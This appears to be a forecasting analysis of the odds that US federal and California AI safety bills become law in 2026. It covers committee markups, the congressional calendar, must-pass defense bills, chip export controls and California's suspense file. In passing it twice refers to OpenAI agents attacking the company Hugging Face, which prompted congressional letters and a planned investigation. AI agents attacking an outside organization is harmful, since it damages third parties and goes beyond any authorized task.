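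The draft drew opposition mostly because it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no". The industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of them had put their names to it.

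News reports also differed on what the draft would do. The Washington Examiner wrote that the draft would not override several recent state measures, including the Illinois bill on the largest AI models. But Trahan's office had said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in Illinois, California and New York, and Roll Call found nothing in the text to distinguish that from preempting them. The sponsors then turned part of the draft into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which removed some reasons for opposition but kept preemption, the most contested part.

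The House Science Committee favorably reported all ten bills listed in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Members considered 30 amendments. They adopted 19 by voice vote, withdrew nine and rejected two, both to a bill on AI education. A markup like this mostly confirms deals that the two parties have already made. The subjects also made agreement easier, since they included research resources, education, the reporting of AI flaws and data standards. The most important bill for safety was Obernolte's, which would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

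These bills then stalled with floor leaders. On 16 September, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders asking for immediate action on AI. They noted that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Some House Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until AI safeguards had passed (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described Johnson's response as "steady hands" but no legislation.

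A lack of time doesn't fully explain this, because House leaders could find floor time for a bill related to AI when they wanted to. On the day of the letter, the House passed a bill on how data centers affect energy costs, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, Saxena's publication.

### When the gatekeepers want a bill

The Senate talks are a useful test because the gatekeepers were writing the bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises Reuters reporting that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were running the talks. Their draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the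 company could have challenged the decision in court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a "rocky road ahead" but still called the bill the most likely route to action that year. On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the talks "could advance this week". By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and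 Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties hadn't agreed on a text and that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

The chair and the majority leader both wanted a bill, so gatekeeping can't explain this failure. They couldn't agree with Klobuchar on its contents, including who would run the safety tests. A forecaster who saw that all three were involved was right to raise the odds, but should have kept them well below 50% as long as no text had been published.

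Cruz's markup shows that a planned date is a weak signal. In June he said the markup would be for bills with a real chance of becoming law. Duball reported on 21 July that Cruz was considering 29 July but hadn't scheduled anything. Stan reports that Cruz later cancelled a markup set for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Other senators had even less control over the schedule. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill in September.

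### Plans for the new Congress

From January, Democrats will control which bills advance, but their plans are still mostly promises. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become Senate majority leader, has said he would move bipartisan bills requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making developers liable for the risks they create (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Such a commitment matters much more from someone who will control the floor than from an ordinary senator. But Van Hollen made it while asking colleagues for their votes, and he hadn't yet won.

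The next chair of Senate Commerce may matter as much. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally take over from Cruz. She wasn't one of the three senators reported to be running the September talks, and in October she published her own framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Under her, the committee would probably start from the framework's six principles rather than Cruz's draft.

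In the House, Trahan will be in the majority, but the new chair of Energy and Commerce will decide whether her bill gets a markup.

### A committee for AI

Democrats in both chambers have proposed a special committee on AI. In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are leading a push for a select committee with subpoena power, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, is reportedly open to it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In the Senate, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper suggested one in a November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, and Van Hollen's plan includes a joint committee of both chambers.

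The resolution creating such a committee would determine whether it could report bills. Most select committees can only investigate and make recommendations. Bills based on the advice of the House's 2019–2022 climate committee, for example, still had to go through the ordinary committees. But in 2002 the House had a select committee assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill became law that November. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, set up in 1946, could report bills to both chambers and dominated nuclear policy for three decades.

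The current proposals look closer to investigative committees. Hickenlooper's letter says the committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" and draw attention to AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen wants existing committees to do more oversight alongside the joint one. LaCasse reports that the House plan may meet resistance from Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI. A new committee that could take bills away from those committees would presumably meet more resistance.

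Suppose a safety bill has a 20% chance of getting out of committee and a 10% chance of becoming law after that, or 2% overall. A select committee that can only investigate might raise the chance of getting out of committee to 25% by building support and expertise, which would bring the forecast to 2.5%. It might also lower that chance if other chairs wait for its findings before acting. A select committee that can report bills, with a chair who wants to report one, might raise the chance to 60% and the forecast to 6%. These figures are guesses, but the power to report bills does make a difference. A forecaster should check whether the resolution creating the committee grants that power before changing the odds by much.

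### Which signals should change a forecast

A signal is useful if it is much more common among bills that become law than among bills that don't. Introduction is useless as a signal because the base rate already covers only introduced bills. A hearing is slightly more useful, but chairs also hold hearings to get publicity, question companies or give members something to show for their work. The same is true of investigations, such as the one Hawley's subcommittee planned into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack. A hearing on a particular bill's text justifies a small increase in its estimated chance of becoming law, but a general hearing on AI risk justifies none.

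A committee's vote to report a bill means much more, and the figures from earlier put a limit on how much. Committees reported about 13.2% of House bills in Yano and colleagues' data, and about 4.3% of House bills became law in Nay's. Even if every one of those laws had come out of a committee, the chance of enactment for a reported bill would be at most

4.3 / 13.2 ≈ 33%,

or 7.6 times the chance for an average bill. The two datasets cover different years, so this is rough. For an AI bill that started at 1%, a committee report would justify a forecast of up to about 8%, and less if the committee reports most bills of that kind. The Science Committee reported all ten of the bills it marked up, so its approval says little about which of the ten has the best chance.

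Committee chairs rarely schedule a markup if they expect to lose the vote, so a formal notice with a date and bill number should raise a forecast almost as much as the committee reporting the bill. A chair saying he hopes to hold a markup should barely change the forecast.

A bill whose sponsor chairs the primary committee also deserves higher odds from the first day, because the person who could block it there wants it to pass. This advantage applies only to the committee stage and is already in the forecast, so forecasters shouldn't add it again in full when the committee reports the bill.

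After a committee reports a bill, the best signal is a place on the House's weekly floor schedule or a Senate leader's motion to end debate on taking up the bill. Both show that a leader has decided to give it floor time. Letters asking leaders to act are a much weaker signal and may even be a bad sign, since members who have been privately promised a vote have little reason to demand one in public.

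## The congressional calendar and must-pass bills

Even leaders who support an AI bill have to find floor time for it before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Every bill still pending then dies, including any that a committee or one chamber has approved.

### How much time a Congress has

Each chamber usually meets on 300 to 400 days in a two-year Congress, and on many of those days it does little more than open and close. Members introduced more than 19,000 measures in the last full Congress, too many for leaders to schedule a debate on each.

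Recurring business takes up much of Congress's time. Congress is supposed to pass twelve spending bills before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. It usually misses that date and passes a stopgap, which sets another deadline a few weeks or months later. The Senate also votes on the president's nominees. Since 2025 its leaders have been able to bundle many lower-ranking executive nominees into a single vote, but each judge still needs a separate vote.

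Election campaigns leave less time to legislate in the second year of a Congress. On 14 September, ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026) reported that both chambers were in Washington for the first time since 23 July, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Members were about to leave again to campaign. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said that month that he didn't see the AI talks producing anything ready for a vote, citing the tight schedule, according to Roll Call.

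The schedule can also be an excuse for not passing a bill. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Senators usually fast-track a bill by requesting unanimous consent, which takes a few minutes, so a shortage of floor time can't explain the objections.

The lame-duck session runs from the election until the new Congress takes over. News From The States' *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026) reported that the 2026 session was due to last five weeks from 9 November, with Republicans still controlling both chambers after losing them in the election. By 30 November less than three weeks remained. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, did not include an AI safety bill among the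 items leaders hoped to finish, which were a funding deal by 11 December, the defense bill, a farm bill, nominations, and bills on energy permits, college athletics and stock trading by members of Congress.

If a Congress ends before the president's ten days to sign or veto a bill have run out, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and that Congress can no longer override him. For the 119th Congress, this risk applies to bills that reach Trump after about 22 December.

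### Why a forecast shouldn't fall evenly with time

Legis1 finds that Congresses nearly double their number of laws after their 534th day, which means they pass almost half of their laws in the last 27% of their time. Lowering a bill's chance a little each month as the deadline approaches would wrongly assume that Congress passes laws at a steady pace.

A forecaster can build this into an estimate with hazards. A bill's hazard in a given month is the rate at which it would become law that month, if it hasn't already. With a hazard of *h*, the chance of getting through the month without enactment is e⁻ʰ. The chance of getting through several months is the product of those figures, and multiplying them adds up the exponents. So

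P(enacted by the deadline) = 1 − exp(−sum of the remaining hazards).

For small numbers a hazard is close to an ordinary probability. A hazard of 0.08, for example, means a 7.7% chance that month.

The table uses invented hazards for an AI provision whose best chance of becoming law is in a year-end bill. December includes the first days of January. The last column shows the forecast if the forecaster starts from the same 9.5% and subtracts an equal amount each month.

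| Forecast made on | Hazard in the coming month | Chance by the deadline | Chance if it fell evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 0.005 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 August | 0 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 1 September | 0.005 | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 October | 0 | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 November | 0.010 | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 December | 0.080 | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The chance of enactment barely falls over the five months, because nobody expected much to happen then. On 1 December, the forecaster who lowered the estimate evenly is at 1.6%, about a fifth of the estimate calculated from the hazards.

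Suppose an AI safety provision has an 8% chance of becoming law in December, with 7 percentage points coming from the defense bill and 1 from everything else. If leaders publish the final text of the defense bill without the provision, the forecast should fall to 1% that same day. If the text includes the provision, the forecast should rise to perhaps 90%.

The hazards are guesses, and forecasters should revise them as news arrives. A quiet August is no reason to change them, but if a chair cancels a September markup, the hazard for December is probably lower too. Hashim's prediction that a new Congress will pass a strong AI bill in the first few months of 2027 looks early, because new Congresses spend their first months choosing chairs and holding hearings, and their busiest December comes in the second year.

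### The 2024 year-end package

Congress came closest to passing a package of AI laws in late 2024. That attempt shows how a November election can remove most of a bill's chance of passing in December.

In May 2024, after nine forums at which senators heard from outside experts, a working group of two Democrats and two Republicans, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a 31-page roadmap. According to Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour*, the group told Senate committees to prepare bills in their own areas and recommended $32 billion for AI innovation. The roadmap contained no bill, so progress depended on how fast the committees worked.

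The Senate Commerce Committee rescheduled its markup several times before meeting on 31 July, just before the August recess, when it approved ten AI bills. The next day, Schumer praised the progress and noted that the Homeland Security Committee had marked up bills as well (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*).

The Future of AI Innovation Act was the most important of the ten for safety. It would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models and wrote voluntary standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), the committee approved this bill by voice vote and the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up shared computing resources for researchers, by 19 votes to 7. Neither bill would have put binding safety duties on AI developers, so enacting both still wouldn't have produced the kind of law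 that RAND's question covered.

Two weeks later, the law firm Mintz made a good forecast in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). It said the bills were unlikely to pass in that Congress because the recess and the election left so little time, and guessed that Schumer meant to attach them to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. Optimism grew anyway, and on 21 October Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024) reported that congressional leaders were considering a lame-duck AI package with money for research and guidelines for using the technology.

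In November 2024, Republicans won the Senate and the presidency and were about to keep the House. Axios' *What to watch on tech in the lame duck* (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year on 12 November. Republicans had little reason to make a deal with Democrats when in a few weeks they would control both chambers and the presidency. Democrats cared most about confirming President Biden's judicial nominees while they still held the Senate. That left the defense bill as the only bill still moving AI legislation forward, and House and Senate negotiators were still discussing which AI measures to include.

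Congressional leaders left the main AI bills out of the must-pass legislation. In December 2024, Axios reported that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, had objected to several AI measures that others hoped to add to must-pass bills. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. At a markup, he had proposed replacing the AI Safety Institute bill with a ten-year ban on anything like Biden's AI order, and no other senator supported him. By December he had much more power over the bills, because he was about to become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and leaders had too few days left to spend a week overcoming one senator's objections.

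Schumer told the Senate that Republicans had walked away after the election, abandoning more than a year of work. Axios summarized him as saying that he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to get AI legislation done before the end of the year. According to the speech in the Congressional Record, they had agreed only that their committees should keep looking for a way to do it. A forecaster who heard the stronger version in October would have been too confident of passage. The package might also have failed without the change in control, since House leaders had never committed to a text.

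In October, a forecaster might have given the package a December hazard of roughly 0.3, or a 26% chance. After the election, about 0.03, or 3%, would have been more sensible, even though the committee votes, bipartisan sponsors and industry support had not changed.

### Who can afford to wait in 2026

In 2026 the Democrats are about to gain control. The outgoing Republican majority has reason to hurry, as WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) predicted in October. But it needs Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate, and Democrats might prefer to write their own AI bill in January.

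Waiting is less attractive for Democrats than it was for Republicans in 2024, because Trump will still be president. Suppose Democrats value their preferred AI law at 100 and a compromise with Thune and Cruz at 50, and passing the compromise would settle the issue for years. They should wait only if they think they have a better than 50% chance of enacting their preferred law later. That seems implausible, since Trump would probably veto it. But a senator who doubts that the compromise is better than current state laws would value it at much less than 50, and would wait even for a small chance of enacting the preferred law.

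### Bills that leaders feel bound to pass

Most AI provisions that become law in December pass as part of another bill. Three kinds of bills are large enough, and important enough to congressional leaders, to carry them.

| Bill | What pushes leaders to act | Votes to end Senate debate | Main obstacle for an AI provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual defense bill | Expiring military authorities and a long tradition | 60 | Agreement from the chairs whose subjects it touches |
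| Spending bills | A government shutdown | 60 | Leaders may strip extras to pass a shorter bill |
| Budget reconciliation | The majority's own tax and spending plans | None (time limit) | The Byrd rule |

The defense bill sets military policy and authorizes spending, though separate bills supply the money. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiate the final text, mostly in private. To include a provision under another committee's jurisdiction, they normally ask that committee's chair to agree. Both chambers then usually vote on the whole package without further amendments. A provision that could never have gotten its own floor vote can be voted on as part of the package, but a single chair can keep it out without publicly explaining why.

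Many bills become law as part of a must-pass bill. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists several whose language was added to the December 2025 defense bill, including one that gives federal survivor benefits to the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers. The Senate passed its version of the annual defense bill as S. 2296, but the final compromise became law as S. 1071, which had started as a bill to move one veteran's remains out of a Texas cemetery. Anyone tracking only S. 2296 would have wrongly recorded that the defense bill failed.

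Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill can also get it past a president who would veto it alone. In the earlier worked example, a president at 20 on the scale of AI regulation vetoes a law at 45 when current policy is at 10, because the law is 25 points from his position and current policy is only 10 points away. If the same law is part of a defense bill whose enactment is worth more than 15 points to him, he signs the bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war.

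A must-pass bill can still be vetoed. Trump vetoed a defense bill on 23 December 2020 over two issues unrelated to AI, legal protections for internet companies and the renaming of military bases. The House overrode him on 28 December by 322 to 87 and the Senate on 1 January by 81 to 13, two days before that Congress ended. The override also enacted the bill's major AI provisions. These were in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate federal AI work and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risks.

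Spending bills have a harder deadline, since agencies close if Congress misses it, but Congress can also strip unrelated provisions from them quickly. In December 2024 leaders agreed on a 1,547-page stopgap full of unrelated legislation. House Republicans dropped it after Trump, then president-elect, complained about "giveaways" to Democrats, as The Washington Times (2024) reported the day before funding ran out. The dropped bill included the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had already passed the Senate. Congress passed the act separately the next spring, about five months later. A forecast that it would pass would therefore have been wrong with a December deadline but right with one a year later.

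### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Budget reconciliation is a procedure for bills that change taxes, spending or the debt limit. The Senate limits debate on these bills to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster and a simple majority is enough. This makes reconciliation attractive to a party that controls Congress and the presidency but lacks 60 senators. The majority usually puts its most important plans in a reconciliation bill, though the bill isn't must-pass in the same way as a spending bill, since nothing shuts down if it fails.

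The Byrd rule keeps non-budget policies out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous", for example because it has no effect on the budget or because its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, and the rest of the bill goes ahead either way.

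A requirement to test AI models before release would almost certainly fail this test, because its purpose is safety and it hardly changes federal spending. Sponsors could instead tie the requirement to money, perhaps by taxing developers who skip an audit or denying them federal contracts. But if the tax raised almost nothing because every company complied, the parliamentarian might well call its budget effect incidental. So even with 56 Senate seats in 2027, Democrats won't have an easy way around the filibuster for AI safety rules. A reconciliation bill would also need Trump's signature.

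### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans used this procedure to try to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium in their tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 to 214. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill. The passage of a huge bill is therefore weak evidence that members support any particular section.

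Cruz rewrote the Senate version of the moratorium to satisfy the Byrd rule. He made it a condition on federal broadband money, which linked it to the budget, and the parliamentarian allowed a narrower form to stay. But the moratorium still lacked the votes to survive. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later.

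The 99–1 vote makes the moratorium look more unpopular among senators than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Once a few Republicans had turned against it, supporters had nothing to gain by voting for the losing side, especially during a night of amendment votes on a bill they wanted to finish. Supporters tried again that year, which they would not have done if 99 senators had truly opposed a moratorium.

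Quinlan reported that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time hoping to add it to the defense bill. Trump publicly backed the idea. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to a defense bill, but the Senate needed 60 votes to end debate on it, so Democrats could block it. Some Republicans and several Republican governors also objected. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill wasn't the best place for the language, and the final text didn't include it. Trump then turned to an executive order, which needed no votes but can't cancel a state's law by itself.

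Supporters of preemption tried different bills and different wording, and lost each time. In 2026 they have mostly tried to make preemption acceptable by combining it with safety rules, as in the draft Roll Call covered in June, which included a three-year freeze. The 2026 fight over AI in the defense bill has been mainly about chips, and preemption seems to have played only a small part.

### Chip controls in the 2026 defense bill

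The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 had a difficult start. In July, the House passed its $1.15 trillion version by only 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a version that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had so far approved.

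Lawmakers have been trying since the summer to add three bills that would limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covered the Chinese government's angry response in July. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives the contents as they stood on 4 December:

| Bill | What it would do |
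|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to match the US rules |

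A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. It would have made chip companies offer scarce chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it as part of its 2025 defense bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and negotiators left it out of the final bill.

In 2026 the same companies had less influence. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, revived interest in the bills in November. In the first week of December, two House committees interviewed him and he appeared at a Senate hearing. Opponents responded by asking for a "clean" defense bill without the chip rules. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that a clean bill would protect the American chip industry. Asking for a clean bill is a common tactic because it lets people oppose a popular provision while supporting the troops.

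Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On 3 December he signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Leaders expected to release the final package within days.

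That day Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Scott's approval probably justifies going higher. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the published text keeps at least two of the bills, a 97% chance that both chambers pass it, and a 95% chance that it becomes law after that, with or without Trump's willing signature. Then

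0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 83%.

These inputs are rough. The first deserves the most attention because negotiators can soften or remove text until they publish it. They have already weakened the MATCH Act, which would now let companies such as the Dutch firm ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning that servicing outright.

The chip rules bind companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines, but put no safety duties on companies that train AI models. If the rules pass, a forecaster who had predicted "a binding federal AI law" might claim success, but their passage would be little evidence of whether Congress is ready to pass the FRONTIER Act.

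### How a deadline helps opponents

The chance that a provision becomes law in a must-pass bill is

P(bill enacted in time) × P(provision in final text | bill enacted).

The defense bill is almost certain to pass, so the chance that a provision attached to it becomes law depends almost entirely on whether the provision stays in the bill. A provision with a 5% chance of staying in a defense bill that is 98% likely to pass has a 4.9% chance of becoming law that way.

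Deadlines lower the second factor for contested provisions. Leaders with a week left can remove one section and keep the rest of the bill, or keep the section and risk losing the whole bill. Even a small group of opponents can therefore get a provision removed if it can credibly threaten a delay. Supporters can make the same threat, but it is usually less credible because they would have to vote against the defense bill over a missing AI section.

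Narrow majorities make such threats more serious. The House passed its defense bill by 216 to 212, so two members changing sides would have defeated it, because a tied vote fails. If leaders lose too many votes in their own party, they need votes from the other one, which favors provisions that both parties like. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the chip bills have bipartisan support, including from Scott and from Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat.

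The best-known cases give a very rough idea of the odds. Congress included the AI initiative act in 2020, but left out the Safety Institute in 2024 and the GAIN AI Act and the moratorium (twice) in 2025. One success in five attempts would suggest a 20% chance for a contested AI provision with powerful sponsors. That is far above the base rate for a standalone bill and far below that of the defense bill, which is almost certain to pass. The sample is tiny, and uncontested provisions probably do much better.

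From January Democrats will decide what goes into these bills, and Trump will still want defense spending. AI safety rules that he dislikes are therefore more likely to become law as part of a must-pass bill than as a standalone one. WilmerHale expected Republicans to consider raising the debt limit before they lose control, so that Democrats couldn't use it to win concessions later. If Republicans do raise it, Democrats will have one fewer must-pass bill to work with, and the defense bill due at the end of 2027 will matter more.

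## State legislatures and governors

California, New York and Illinois enacted their AI safety laws as standalone bills. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in all three states, so a bill seldom needs Republican votes. None has a filibuster like the U.S. Senate's.

In California a bill needs a majority of each chamber's full membership, which is 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Democrats won 60 Assembly seats in 2024, so a bill could pass there without Republican votes even if 19 Democrats didn't vote. A sponsor mostly has to worry about other Democrats, including the governor.

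Fixed deadlines also help. Unlike Congress, many state legislatures set dates during the session by which a bill has to advance. Many bills die at these deadlines, but the deadlines also force leaders to choose which bills to keep, and sponsors know when they have to settle for a weaker text.

### California's 2026 calendar

California's two-year session ended in 2026, so a bill that missed a deadline couldn't carry over into the next year.

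| Date | What had to happen | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | A bill introduced in 2026 passes the chamber where it started | The bill dies |
| 13 August | The second chamber's fiscal committee releases it | The bill dies |
| 31 August | Both chambers pass the same text | The bill dies |
| 30 September | The governor signs or vetoes it | The bill becomes law unsigned |

A bill that passes the first chamber has made real progress but can still fail. The Senate passed two bills clearly relevant to safety, SB 833 on AI systems in critical infrastructure in 2025 and SB 1106 on AI agents in 2026. An Assembly committee stopped both in August 2026.

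A California bill still pending a few days before the 31 August deadline won't necessarily fail. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the day of the deadline, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### The suspense file

California bills with an estimated state cost of $150,000 or more generally go onto a list called the suspense file, according to Szigeti (2026) in *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action*, written for the state's special districts. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee keeps its own list and decides at a single hearing which bills on it can advance. The official reason for considering the bills together is to let members see their combined cost before choosing among them.

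The Appropriations committees hold suspense file hearings twice a year, in spring for bills from their own chamber and in August for bills from the other. On 13 August 2026 they considered more than 800 measures. The table counts the outcomes reported in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). "AI measures" are those whose subject line mentions AI, chatbots, automated decision systems, digital replicas or synthetic performers.

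| Committee | All measures | Held | AI measures | AI measures held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 293 | 80 (27%) | 12 | 4 |
| Senate | 566 | 149 (26%) | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 859 | 229 (27%) | 22 | 6 (27%) |

(Szigeti gives 561 for the Senate, probably because the committee's sheet includes a few bills that weren't on the suspense file. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), from an association of rural counties, gives a total that is well below the committees' own.)

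The committees held AI measures at the same rate as other bills. With only 22 AI measures, the underlying rate could easily be 15% or 45%, but there is no sign that committees were more likely to hold AI bills.

Besides SB 833 and SB 1106, the Assembly committee held a bill on digital replicas in health care and a resolution to set up a working group on the use of AI. The Senate committee held a bill on copyrighted training data and one calling for a report on AI's effect on jobs. Mild bills may usually have an advantage, but the working group and report proposals, about as mild as AI legislation gets, were held while a bill restricting how employers use automated decisions survived.

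The committees gave no reasons for holding bills. The Assembly's sheet often describes the amendments to bills that passed, but marks the others only "Hold in committee". The Senate's sheet records a vote for nearly every bill that passed and none for those the committee held, so no senator had to go on record against a popular proposal. The committees block bills on a very large scale, and money may not be the real reason.

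Outsiders get little reliable news before the hearing, so the overall rate of about one in four is a sensible estimate of a bill's risk. The signs are clearer for a few bills. Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly committee, added herself as a joint author of SB 1119 when the committee released it. The bill protects minors who use companion chatbots, and Newsom signed it four weeks later.

### From the suspense file to the governor's desk

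Sixteen of the 22 AI measures advanced on 13 August. Newsom signed at least four of them (SB 813, SB 947, SB 1119 and AB 1405). The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes new laws that match three more, two on AI in health care and one on AI at public colleges, so he probably signed those too. He also vetoed some of the year's AI and privacy bills.

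The next table follows some of the more important bills, including two related to AI that the count by subject line leaves out.

| Bill | Subject | 13 August | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Certifying organizations that verify AI safety | Passed, amended | Signed in September |
| AB 1405 | Rules for AI auditors | Passed 5–2 | Signed in September |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots and minors | Passed | Signed 10 September |
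| SB 947 | Firing and discipline by automated systems | Passed | Signed 30 September |
| SB 951 | Notice when AI replaces jobs | Passed, amended | Signed 30 September |
| AB 1864 | Customer checks by gene synthesis companies | Passed 7–0, amended | Signed 30 September |
| SB 833 | AI in critical infrastructure | Held | Died |
| SB 1106 | AI agents | Held | Died |

SB 813 and AB 1405 are the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. They create a system for approving outside organizations that check AI models, but Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, notes that they don't require companies to use them. A forecaster who had predicted that California would "pass an AI audit law" in 2026 was right. One who had predicted that it would make frontier developers undergo audits was wrong. (Newsom called the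 framework the first in the nation, while WilmerHale counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.)

These figures allow a rough estimate for a bill on the suspense file in August. It has about a 73% chance of getting off. Suppose it then has a 90% chance of passing both chambers by 31 August, which is a guess, and an 86.5% chance of escaping a veto, which is Newsom's record over eight years. Then

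0.73 × 0.90 × 0.865 ≈ 57%.

If the committee releases the bill, the estimate rises from 57% to 78%, and it rises to 86.5% if both chambers pass it. A state bill that would bind companies starts the year at about 10%, so a California bill that lasts until August has cleared most of the obstacles. The estimate for a contested safety mandate should start somewhat below 57%, because such a bill is more likely to lose votes on the floor or be vetoed.

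### The governor as the last veto player

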